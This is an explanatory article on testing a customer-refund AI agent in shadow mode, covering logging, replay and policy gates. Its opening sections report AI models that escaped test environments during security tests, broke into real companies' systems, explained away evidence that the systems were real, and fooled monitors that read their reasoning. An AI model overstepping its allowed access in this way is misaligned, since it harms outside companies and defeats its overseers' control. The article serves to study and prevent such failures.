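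Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, since Claude kept calling its surroundings a simulation. It now thinks the models were also reckless and explained away evidence that the systems were real. In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, at points near its harmful actions, with a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. It stopped immediately in 90% of the reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that a clear instruction is worth including in a shadow test but can't replace a closed network.

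Anthropic temporarily stopped its security tests and built a monitor that checks calls before they run and blocks attempts to leave the test environment. It now requires outside testers to verify the network settings before every test and monitor each run live. The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Meta's case became public a few days later. On 5 August, the company confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model had made changes to the other company's internal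 systems. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. The fullest account of what changed afterwards comes from Irregular.

On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had gained access to systems at three real companies during tests in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access but had it by mistake, and that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Google learned of this at the end of July but, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), didn't think it had to make the cases public. Its reason, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, was that Gemini had stopped once it identified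 the companies as real, which Google took as a sign that its safety measures worked. Google says it made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process.

Google's reasoning relies heavily on the model's decision to stop. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, and three stops are too few to show how it would behave in a hundred such runs. When Anthropic's researchers reran the model involved in the third incident from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack in most cases, so its original stop may have been luck.

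Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had checked the fictional name but missed a little-known real web address. It has disabled the test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's setup with clients in writing and to recheck names before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar case with Irregular, according to the security news site The Record.

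The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest break-in known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in a hacking test. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the harmful software because they accepted its conclusion that the environment was simulated. The shop's monitor should therefore check refunds and changed rows, not the agent's explanations. Detection would also be easier than it was for Irregular, because a shadow agent should make no real refunds.

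### What applies to a business agent

We can't estimate from these cases how often a support agent would escape from a shadow run. The agents in those cases had instructions to break into systems, ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and in Anthropic's incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The shop's agent handles a ticket in about a minute and has no reason to attack anyone. But the shop assumes, as the testers did, that nothing its agent does can reach a real system.

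Faults in the simulator can make an escape more likely. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. The company now asks testers to confirm beforehand that a task is solvable. If the shop's simulated `issue_refund` keeps returning errors, its agent may look for another way to pay the customer, perhaps through a tool that the simulator doesn't cover.

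The shop can test its isolation before each shadow run. An engineer works inside the agent's environment with the agent's credentials, bypasses the simulator, and tries to open an outside web page, change a row in a test order and refund one cent on that order. All three attempts should fail, and the monitor should record them. If the refund goes through, the shop should not start the run, though it will have lost only one cent.

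## What to record, and how faithfully a run can be repeated

A shadow run that touches no real system leaves only its log. The shop will use the log to judge the agent, to try out new refund rules, and perhaps to explain, months later, why the agent proposed a strange refund. By then the order, the rules and possibly the model will have changed, so nobody can recover a field that wasn't logged.

### The intent record

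The earlier record of the kettle refund has six fields, enough to see what the agent proposed. A record that also supports replay needs more:

| Field | Record for the kettle refund | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Order and time | run 7714, call 2, 14:02:11 | What had the agent already done? |
| Call as the model wrote it | `issue_refund`: order "48213", amount 64.0, reason "damaged on arrival" | Did the model make the mistake, or the program around it? |
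| Call in normal form | refund; order 48213, item 1; 6,400 US cents; original card; hash `a91f…` | Has the agent proposed this action before? |
| Tool responses so far | the full reply from `read_order` | What information did the agent have? |
| State | pointer to a snapshot of the order at 14:02:10 | What was true, whether or not the agent had looked it up? |
| Model and prompt | dated model version; full prompt and settings as sent | Which version behaved like this? |
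| Rules in force | refund rules, version 12 | What did the shop permit at the time? |
| Verdict | allow, under the $500 rule | What did the policy gate decide, and why? |
| Reply to the agent | "success", refund number SIM-7714-2, from simulator version 5 | Could the simulator have caused a later mistake? |

Recording both the tool responses and the state helps locate a fault. Suppose the snapshot shows an earlier refund of $20. If the stored reply from `read_order` includes the refund, the agent overlooked it. If the reply omits it, the fault lies with the tool or the simulator.

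The record should contain the settings the program actually sent. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs for Anthropic's models list a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but the requests omitted this setting. The study's program also filled in a default label whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer. The logs don't show which labels were defaults, so a reader can't tell a model's choice from the program's failure to read its answer. Storing the original answer next to the label the program recorded avoids this problem.

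A much shorter record is enough for some purposes. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a design for a policy gate, proposes one with seven fields:

$$r_i = (i,\ h_A,\ v_P,\ h_S,\ d,\ t,\ p).$$

Here $i$ is the record's place in the order, $v_P$ the version of the rules, $d$ the verdict and $t$ the time. The other three are hashes of the proposed action ($h_A$), the relevant state ($h_S$) and the previous record ($p$). A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes it. An auditor can use the hashes to check whether someone has altered the action or the state, but the shop has to keep both elsewhere, since nobody can recover them from a hash. The record leaves out the agent's prompts and reasoning on purpose, so it supports policy replay, but an engineer couldn't run the agent again from it.

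### What a summary leaves out

Tool responses can take up a lot of log space, so a developer may store only a one-line summary of each. For the kettle ticket, the summary might be "order found, $64, delivered". Suppose the full response also included the warehouse note "spare lids in stock", and the clerk read it and offered the customer a lid. A reviewer who has only the summary can't tell whether the agent ignored the note or never received it.

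The summary also makes a later comparison of models less reliable. If the shop gives a new model the stored line instead of the full reply, the new model will probably propose a refund too, because nothing in the line suggests a spare lid. It will then look no better than the old model, although it might have offered the lid if it had received the note. *Counterfactual Logging*, a tianpan.co blog post, describes this problem in teams that stored a model's answers in full but only summarised what its tools returned.

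Sometimes the agent's program shortens a long reply before passing it to the model. The post recommends storing both versions. Together they show what the model received and what the program removed.

A replay also needs the tool's full reply, not just a hash of it. For some kinds of tools, *NovaFabric* keeps only hashes of the results unless the operator chooses one of its two most detailed recording levels, so it can't feed those results back to an agent in a replay. The logs in *Replayable Financial Agents* had a worse gap. When a decision changed between trials, the program rewrote the logs for that case and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so the results were missing for the cases that most needed an explanation.

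### Putting calls in normal form

The same refund can reach the log in several forms. One run gives the amount as 64, another as "64.00", and a third lists the reason before the order number. To count how often the agent proposed a refund, or to make sure that equal refunds get equal verdicts, the shop first has to convert them all to one form. Fatmi calls the result a canonical action representation and describes how to produce it:

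1. A program receives the agent's proposal, which may be a tool call or plain text.
2. It keeps the parts that determine the action and drops the rest, such as the agent's explanation.
3. It enters these parts in a fixed set of fields: who is acting, on which system, the operation, the object, the parameters, how far the effects reach, and the context. It fills in default values, sorts the fields and replaces synonyms with one agreed term.
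4. It computes a hash of the result.

In one of Fatmi's examples, an agent proposes the same email three times. The first two proposals list the fields in different orders, and the third adds a space after the text and an empty extra field. All three become the same string, with the same hash. In a test of 10,000 conversions, the prototype also produced a single hash. However, the test used controlled variants, so it is weak evidence of how the prototype handles variants the developers didn't expect.

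In a harder example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two tool calls, named "deploy" and "release", all become the same action. No program can work out from the words alone that they mean the same thing. At some companies, deploying puts new software on the servers and releasing makes it visible to customers, so the same rule would merge two different actions. Even removing a space, which is harmless in an email, would be an error in a tool that sets passwords.

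Two identical calls can also have different effects. Suppose a customer orders two mugs at $12 each, which arrive in separate parcels. The first mug is broken, and the agent refunds $12 on the order with the reason "damaged on arrival". A week later the second mug arrives broken, and the agent correctly makes the same call again. But if the agent had repeated the first call because the payment system was slow to respond, the second refund would have been a double payment. The second call has the same normal form and hash in both cases.

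This matters because Fatmi also uses the hash to stop duplicates. Unless the rules allow repeats, an action with a given hash can run only once. In a test with a million duplicate requests, none ran twice. For the shop, this would prevent the double payment, but it would also block the refund for the second mug. Declaring refunds repeatable would allow both.

The shop can solve this by adding the item to the call, as in the record above. Refunds for the two mugs then get different hashes, while a repeated refund for the same mug gets the same hash. So the claim that equivalent proposals share one record holds for differences in wording, provided someone has written the right rules. Fatmi acknowledges that normal form does not resolve ambiguity in an underspecified proposal, such as a call that lacks the detail separating two actions.

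Merging two different actions is usually the more dangerous mistake, because an approval for a harmless action could then cover a harmful one. The shop should test its conversion on pairs of calls that must match and on similar-looking pairs that must stay separate. It should also keep every original call so that it can recompute the normal forms after correcting a rule.

### Why a rerun rarely matches

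Even with a complete record, rerunning the agent on the same ticket will often produce a different run. One reason is that models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring word, but the scores can still vary slightly between runs.

The variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every result. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model adds up huge quantities of numbers for every word. Providers process requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware divides up the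 additions. The model's scores for the kettle ticket can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ. In an agent, changing one word in a search can change the result. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same data problem three times. It called the same four tools in the same order each time, but in the first run it worded one search differently and found nothing. In the other two runs, that search returned an entry about 50 earlier cases. The study doesn't establish what caused the different wording.

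Other causes lie outside the model's arithmetic:

- **Hosted models.** A provider can change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing its name. Users can't check whether the provider still performs the same computation. A seed, the starting number for a random-number generator, doesn't guarantee the same output either.
- **Data.** By the time of the rerun, a clerk may have refunded the order or closed the ticket.
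- **Clocks.** A customer who was within the 30-day return period during the first run may be outside it during the second. Login tokens also expire.
- **Retries.** A slow service can lead the program to send the same request twice. If the log counts both attempts as separate calls, it will contain double refunds that never happened. *NovaFabric* had a similar error in its records of model calls, where releases before version 0.105 stored a doubled count.

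An engineer can repeat a run without removing all these causes by recording everything that enters the agent's program from outside and supplying it again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging systems with several agents, gives four conditions for this. The task, code and settings must stay fixed. The program must always do the same thing when it gets the same input in the same state. The record must contain every outside response and scheduling decision that affects the state. Before the replay returns a stored response, it must check that the program is making the same request at the same point. The model and the tools can be unpredictable, since the replay doesn't call them. The replay won't reproduce the original delays or the exact timing of parallel work.

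The shop can meet these conditions for only some parts of a ticket. *Proof of Execution* (2026) distinguishes computations that always give the same result, data that can be captured in a snapshot, and unpredictable inputs that nobody captured. Adding up the prices in an order belongs to the first category, the order itself to the second, and a courier's tracking page that the agent read but the shop didn't store to the third. The paper also points out that a faithful replay is consistent with its record, which may differ from the world at the time of the replay.

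### What each kind of replay guarantees

*NovaFabric* makes these differences explicit by defining what each of its five modes does:

| Mode | Does the agent's program run again? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | The record, for reading only |
| Semantic | No | A score for how similar the recorded responses are in wording, not in meaning |
| Exact | No | A report on whether the software environment was fixed and every model call had a seed |
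| Mocked | Yes | A rerun with stored model responses and, where available, stored tool results |
| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | A rerun in which the user has changed some of the stored model responses |

The name "exact" is misleading because the mode only checks whether a run meets conditions that make an exact repeat more likely. A seed doesn't guarantee the same output, so a run can pass the check and still produce different output when repeated.

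In mocked mode, the program around the model runs again, but with stored responses in place of new model output. On the kettle ticket, the program receives the stored instruction to refund $64 and processes it. If an engineer has since introduced a bug that drops the item number, the replay can reveal it. By default, the replay stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no stored response, or finishes without using all the stored responses. This is a good default because if a missing response were made up, the rest of the replay would no longer reflect the original run.

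An operator can switch to a permissive setting that lets the replay continue after a mismatch and records the mismatch. Under this setting, some kinds of model calls go to the real provider. Tool calls with no stored result run live only if the operator has allowed calls of that type. *NovaFabric* reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a replay needs the same closed network as a shadow run.

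The published evidence for mocked mode is still limited. The earlier *NovaFabric* paper reports an evaluation in which none of ten scenarios made a live model call, but only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, mainly because the system couldn't yet supply stored tool results. Later releases can supply them for several types of tools, but the developer hasn't repeated the evaluation.

Another tool, agrepl, sits between the agent and the network, records all the traffic, and later returns the stored responses with the network switched off. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports 250 replays of five workloads with a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible value. The median time per step fell by 98.3%, probably because no model has to compute an answer during replay.

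That result shows that agrepl could record the traffic of these five workloads and return it correctly. It doesn't measure how often a model would make the same decisions again, because the model made none. With a fidelity of 1.0, the shop's engineers could study the run with the strange refund as often as they like, without cost or risk. They would have to call the live model to find out whether the agent would propose the refund again.

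### Repeating the actions without the model

Actions can have different results even when the model's decisions stay fixed. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps such as messaging, music and payments. The agent acts by writing Python code, which the researchers reran unchanged in a fresh copy of the benchmark. They did this first with the recorded settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, and then with an additional reset of the random-number generator before every step. A run counted as repeated only if it matched the original in two separate attempts.

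| What had to match the original | Recorded settings | Random numbers also reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run in the last two rows remained unknown because it never finished within the time limit.

Most of the mismatches in the first row were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to repeat with the recorded settings, the first difference was in the printed expiry time of a login token. At least 24 of these 25 ended with the same database changes and test results as the original. In the other four of the 29, the stored data differed, including password-reset codes, even though the printed output and test results matched.

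The middle row is probably the most relevant to the shop, which needs to know whether a replay produces the same refunds and records. But Liu and Lu's replays used fixed code, which ignores a changed expiry time, whereas a live agent reads the text and might decide to log in again. The last row is a weak test because a replay of a failed run can fail in the same way even if much of its data has changed.

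A match on all three measures also doesn't guarantee that the next step will go the same way. In one run with 20 logins, both versions of the replay matched the original. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to use the first token to read and change a playlist. With the recorded settings, the 20 logins had created 20 different tokens, so the first one still worked after the logout, and the playlist gained an entry. With the resets, every login had created the same token, so logging out disabled it and the music service rejected both requests.

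In a separate test on the same run, both versions made an identical request for a password-reset code. They got the same reply but stored different data, because their random-number generators had reached different positions. Both codes may have been valid, so the difference wasn't necessarily harmful. The two calls would correctly have the same normal form, and explaining why their effects differed would require a record of the state.

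Liu and Lu chose this run to show how such differences arise, so it doesn't show how common they are. The differences affect re-execution from a recorded point, where the purpose is to see what happens next. A snapshot of the shop should therefore include active logins and the state of any random-number generator, as well as the orders. The simulator can avoid some of the problem by building its invented refund numbers from the run and call numbers, like SIM-7714-2 in the record above, so that repeating a step always produces the same number.

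### Which parts of a live rerun repeat

When a live model reruns a case, it tends to repeat its final decision more often than the steps that led to it. *Replayable Financial Agents* ran models several times on invented cases about suspicious transactions and faulty data. Claude Sonnet 4 ran 50 of the faulty-data cases three times each. It reached the same decision every time in 84% of them, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

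In one of these cases, the data contained a negative trade price, and the agent decided to quarantine it in all three runs. In the first run it also called a simulated tool for passing the problem to a person, but the records of the other two show no such call. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference, which matters for write access because the extra call could have sent a colleague a message if the tool had been real.

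Decisions can also vary more than tool sequences. On the suspicious transactions, the model GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools in 92% of cases but its decision in only 86%. The sequence leaves out the tools' arguments and results, so a record of tool names can stay the same while the decision changes.

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian also compared arguments and results, using newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times. Each case's score is the share of runs that match the most common outcome. Terra and Sonnet averaged about 95% and 94% for decisions, 69% and 67% for the order of the tools, and 52% and 45% when the arguments and results had to match too. A case scores 33% even when all three runs differ, so the models repeated a path exactly much less often than the last two figures might suggest.

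Some of this variation is unimportant. An exact comparison treats two differently worded explanations as different arguments, even if they mean the same thing. A normal form that drops such explanations would raise the score for the shop's refunds. It shouldn't drop the text of an email, though, since the customer will read it.

How much freedom the task allows also affects how repeatable a run is. When Khatchadourian gave two smaller models a task with four fixed lookups, they repeated their decisions and complete paths exactly in every case with valid records, over eight runs each. The shop could make its agent more repeatable by fixing the order of routine steps in ordinary code and leaving only the judgement about the complaint to the model.

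A shadow mode log usually contains one run per ticket, but the agent might act differently if the ticket were run again. If the agent pays twice in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and three independent runs will miss it 73% of the time. Running a sample of tickets several times, each time from a fresh copy of the ticket's original state, would give the shop a rough idea of how much the agent's behaviour varies.

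All these comparisons depend on a complete log. To test the effect of missing entries, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each had lost the same calls. A check for required tools detected the deletion in only 24 records, because the tools were optional in the other 24. Comparing the log with a second record, which the program made as each tool finished, revealed the deletion in all 48. The shop can similarly compare the number of refunds in its intent log with the number that the payment simulator received.

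### Personal data, retention and tampering

A log that supports replay will be large and contains names, addresses, complaints and payment details. The tianpan.co post estimates that it takes up about ten times as much space as a log of outputs alone, though it gives no measurements. The post suggests keeping full records for 30 days and a smaller sample after that, and storing repeated material, such as the system's standing instructions, only once. The shop would have to set its own periods, because deleting the evidence after 30 days would be a mistake if customers can dispute a refund for 90.

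Sensitive data is hard to remove from recordings. *NovaFabric* stores full prompts and model responses at every recording level, including the one called "minimal". It scans them for secrets, and in its evaluation a corrected set of rules removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys unchanged. But the scanner looks for known patterns and, according to its documentation, can miss things such as passwords, several kinds of access tokens and personal data in general. *NovaFabric* has a separate tool for masking personal data, which the operator has to switch on.

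Masking can also interfere with replay. If the log replaces every address with "[removed]", a rerun can't show whether the agent confused two customers. The tianpan.co post recommends replacing each value with a code that stays the same throughout the log, so that the agent can still tell customers apart. This works for account numbers, but it works less well if the agent has to notice that an address is incomplete.

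Deletion can also conflict with other duties. If the shop is in a legal dispute about a refund, it may have to keep a record that the customer has asked it to erase. *NovaFabric* handles this with a legal hold, which blocks deletion and the erasure of personal data until someone with the right permission releases the hold.

The log also has to be trustworthy, especially if the team that built the agent controls the log and wants approval to launch. In Fatmi's design, each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes, removes or reorders a record in the middle, the hashes no longer match. This makes tampering visible but doesn't prevent it. Someone with full control of the log could still hide a change by recalculating every later hash, or delete the most recent records without breaking the chain. The shop can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash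 to someone outside the team.

*NovaFabric* adds digital signatures and, optionally, timestamps from an outside service. In tests, its verification detected all three kinds of tampering that the developer tried. But anyone who holds the signing key can sign a record that was false from the start, and no later check will detect it.

Some events may also never reach the log. In its evaluation, *NovaFabric* recorded every expected model call and every expected call through the standard tool connection, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for. If the recorder fails, *NovaFabric* by default notes the gap and lets the agent continue. That makes sense for a live service, where stopping the agent would affect customers. In shadow mode, a clerk handles the ticket anyway, so the shop should stop the run and repeat it once the recorder works again.

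### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, keeping a log will be a legal duty. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. Other articles require both parties to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different rule.

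The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit would normally count as high-risk, while one that issues refunds for kettles most likely would not. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a later amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

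Article 12 requires much less than the intent record above contains. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't mention stored tool responses, replay or protection against tampering. A company could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to reconstruct why its agent made a particular payment.

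## Replaying recorded actions under different rules

Suppose the shop has a month of shadow runs in its log and wants to know how a stricter refund rule would have affected them. Running the agent again on the old tickets would be a poor test, because the agent may act differently for reasons unrelated to the rule. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, an agent handled the same faulty price three times. It looked up earlier fixes twice in one run and three times in each of the other two. A rule allowing only two such lookups would have stopped two of the three runs, and which two would have depended on chance. Policy replay avoids this problem by applying the new rule to the recorded actions without running the agent again.

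### The gate as a function

Fatmi defines the gate as a function with three inputs and three possible results:

$$\mathcal{B}: (A, P, S) \to \{\text{permit},\ \text{defer},\ \text{deny}\}.$$

Here $A$ is the proposed action in its normal form, $P$ the rules, and $S$ the state of the system. A deferred action waits until something changes. For the kettle refund, $A$ is a refund of $64 on order 48213, $P$ is version 12 of the refund rules, and $S$ includes the fact that the shop has not yet refunded anything on this order.

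Some rules, such as a limit of $500 per refund, depend only on the action. Others, such as a cap on total spending or calls per hour, also depend on the state. Fatmi treats a person's approval as part of the state. When a manager approves a deferred refund, the approval is added to the state $S$ and the gate checks the refund again. The gate can still deny it, for example because a clerk has since paid the customer.

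The same three inputs must always give the same verdict. To make sure of this, Fatmi advises that the gate should neither contact other systems nor change any data while it judges an action. Anything it needs from outside has to be in $S$ beforehand. A replay then only has to call the function again with the new rules $P'$:

$$d' = \mathcal{B}(A, P', S).$$

Replay doesn't call a model or run any tools, so the things that make an agent's reruns differ cannot affect the result. In one of Fatmi's examples, the gate defers an email under version 12 of the rules. A replay with the same inputs gives "defer" again. Stricter rules change the result to "deny", and a change in the state can have the same effect.

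Replay is also fast. Fatmi's prototype typically needed about a millisecond to judge an action on an ordinary developer's computer. The shop's agent proposes about 12,000 refunds a month, so replaying the whole month would take roughly 12 seconds, and the shop could compare dozens of possible limits in an afternoon. Fatmi, who develops the system, measured this speed on synthetic actions. The tests covered speed and consistency, and deliberately did not assess whether the rules were good.

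### When the stored inputs aren't enough

A new rule may need data that was never recorded. For example, the shop may want to limit each customer's refunds per month, but its log contains only the refunds on each order. The replay's result then depends on how the gate handles missing data. Fatmi's gate denies an action if it lacks a required input, so every refund in the log would appear as a decision flip. Cedar, the rule language that Amazon's agent platform uses, skips any rule that produces an error. If the new limit is a rule that forbids refunds, Cedar would skip it every time, and the replay would show no flips. Neither result shows how the rule would affect refunds, so the replay should keep a separate count of the intents it couldn't judge.

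A related problem is how much of the state to store. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) examines this for approvals that may be out of date. Its system takes a fingerprint of the state when someone approves an action, and judges the approval again if the fingerprint has changed. On a library of constructed cases, a fingerprint of the whole state and one of only the facts relevant to the decision both caught all 15 outdated approvals. The broader fingerprint triggered 23 new judgements and the narrower one 19. On a separate set of stress cases, the broader one triggered 74 and the narrower one none. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so these numbers don't predict how often a company would have to repeat an approval.

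They do suggest a way to save work. If the facts that a rule uses haven't changed, its verdict can't have changed either, so there's no need to judge the action again. But the shop can't use this shortcut to decide what to log, because the relevant facts depend on the rules. For example, the new limit depends on the customer's monthly total, which doesn't matter under the present refund rules. It is therefore safer to store more of the state than today's rules need.

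Some gates also contain models. Since June 2026, rules on Amazon's platform can use the results of classifiers that detect harmful content or exposed private data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A classifier may score the same text differently after an update, so rerunning it on last month's emails would mix the effects of the new rule and the updated classifier. If the log contains the original scores, the shop can replay a new threshold exactly by comparing those scores with it.

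However, the scores have to cover the range between the old and new thresholds, where verdicts will change. In an example from AWS, an operator tries out a rule that blocks violent content with a score above 0.7, then lowers the threshold to 0.65. According to one part of the instructions, the gate reports a score for every request, but according to another, it does so only for requests that the rule matched. If the second description is correct, a trial at 0.7 gives no scores between 0.65 and 0.7. Starting the trial with a threshold near zero avoids the problem.

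### Amazon's LOG_ONLY mode

Amazon's platform can also test new rules on live calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gate sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code. It checks every call against all the rules, each of which is set to "ACTIVE" or "LOG_ONLY". Only the active rules determine whether the call goes through. The log-only rules are candidates, and the gate records what they would have done.

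Two of the resulting counts are especially useful. "LogOnlyMatches" is the number of calls to which a candidate applied. "LogOnlyDecisionFlips" is the number whose verdict would have changed if the candidate had been active. A candidate that forbids refunds above $400 would match a refund of $600, but it wouldn't flip the verdict if the active rules already limited refunds to $500.

LOG_ONLY is also the name of a setting for the whole gate. With that setting, the gate still produces verdicts, but the gateway doesn't enforce any of them, including those from active rules. An operator who means to test a single rule but changes the gate's setting by mistake switches off every limit on a live agent.

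This mode has an advantage over a replay because it uses current data, but the shop has to wait days or weeks for enough calls to accumulate. A replay can test any number of rules on the same month of stored data. This mode also requires the agent to be live, or at least in a shadow run, so that it produces calls to judge.

AWS calls the number of flips the key signal for deciding when to activate a candidate: "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic." This is true in a narrow sense, but operators can easily infer more from a zero than it supports.

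### What zero flips can hide

Whether the gate allows a call depends on how the rules combine. In Cedar, each rule either permits or forbids calls. The gate allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, so it denies any call that no rule covers.

Suppose the shop's only active rule permits refunds up to $500. The shop is testing two candidate rules, one that permits refunds up to $1,000 and another that forbids refunds above $500 on orders more than 30 days old. The agent proposes a $700 refund on a 45-day-old order.

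| Rules in force | Verdict on the $700 refund |
|---|---|
| The active rule alone | Deny, because nothing permits it |
| With the new permit | Permit |
| With the new forbid | Deny |
| With both | Deny |

AWS's gate tests each candidate separately against the active rules, so it computes the second and third rows but not the fourth. It records one flip for the new permit and none for the new forbid, without which the gate would still have denied the refund.

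If the shop activates both rules, AWS's statement still holds for the forbid, which blocks nothing that went through before. But the shop may have counted 20 flips for the permit and expect 20 more refunds to go through, while the forbid stops some or all of them. If the shop instead activates the permit in March and the forbid in April, relying on February's count of zero for the forbid, the forbid will block refunds like those customers received throughout March.

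If rules look only at the call itself, this problem can't arise when every candidate shows zero flips for the same calls, because activating the candidates together changes none of those verdicts. Only a new forbid could block a call that currently goes through, and that forbid would have had a flip of its own. Similarly, if a call is blocked only because no active rule permits it, only a new permit could let it through, and that permit would also have had a flip of its own. A call that an active rule forbids stays blocked whatever rules the shop adds. Removing an old rule is different, because the old rule may have been hiding a candidate's effect.

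The number of matches helps find hidden effects. If a forbid has 30 matches and no flips, other rules already denied all 30 calls, and the shop should check whether it plans to change any of those rules. It can then activate the permit first and restart the forbid's count, so that the gate takes the new permit into account. Replaying the stored intents through the complete set of future rules is quicker and gives the fourth row of the table directly.

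A count of zero also means something different for a permit rule, which can't block anything. Its flips are calls that the current rules block and the new rule would allow. For an agent with write access, these flips deserve a closer look than those of a forbid rule, because each is a write that nobody has allowed so far.

A broken rule can also produce zero flips. If the new forbid rule refers to the order's age by the wrong name, Cedar skips it on every call, so the rule blocks no traffic, as AWS promises, but doesn't protect the shop. The number of flips can also be too low if the gate didn't finish checking the candidates. AWS counts these incomplete checks separately. Before relying on a zero, the shop should send the gate a few invented refunds that the rule must stop.

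Even if a replay correctly shows that a rule would change no decisions, that result covers only the calls the agent made during the trial. A rule about returned Christmas presents, for example, may change no decisions in November but block hundreds of refunds in January.

### A monthly refund cap

The rules in the examples so far apply to each refund separately. Many useful rules also depend on what happened earlier, and replaying even a complete record under them can produce the wrong verdict.

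Suppose the shop is considering capping refunds at $300 per customer per month. The gate would deny any refund that takes a customer's total above the cap. The log contains refunds of $150, $120, $90 and $25, in that order, to one customer in the same month. The old rules permitted all four.

The simplest replay checks each refund using the total logged at the time. A replay can instead recompute the total as it runs, adding only the refunds that the new rule permits.

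| Refund | Recorded total before it | Verdict | Recomputed total before it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $0 | Permit | $0 | Permit |
| $120 | $150 | Permit | $150 | Permit |
| $90 | $270 | Deny | $270 | Deny |
| $25 | $360 | Deny | $270 | Permit |

Both methods deny the third refund, a $90 payment that would bring the total to $360. With recorded totals, the gate also denies the fourth refund, for $25, because the recorded $360 includes the $90 it just refused. If the cap had been in force, the total would have stayed at $270 after the third request, and the fourth refund would have brought it to $295, within the cap.

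The error can be much larger. Suppose the first refund is for $310, followed by ten of $20 each. With recorded totals, the gate denies all eleven. With recomputed totals, it denies only the first, since the other ten add up to $200.

If the shop tested its cap in LOG_ONLY mode, the test would use the recorded kind of total. The candidate doesn't block anything in that mode, so the shop pays the $90 and its books show $360 when the next refund arrives. Waiting longer doesn't correct this error, which starts again each month.

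In general, the gate's verdicts can change the state that it uses for later verdicts. A replay has to carry these changes forward:

$$d'_i = \mathcal{B}(A_i, P', S'_i), \qquad S'_{i+1} = U(S'_i, A_i, d'_i).$$

$A_i$ is the $i$-th recorded action, $S'_i$ the recomputed state before it, and $d'_i$ the new verdict. The function $U$ updates the state. In the example, it adds the refund to the total only if the gate permitted it. If no rule uses anything that earlier verdicts can change, the shop can skip $U$ and judge the intents in any order. Otherwise it has to start from a known total and go through each customer's refunds in sequence, because the gate can deny a different one of the same four refunds if their order changes.

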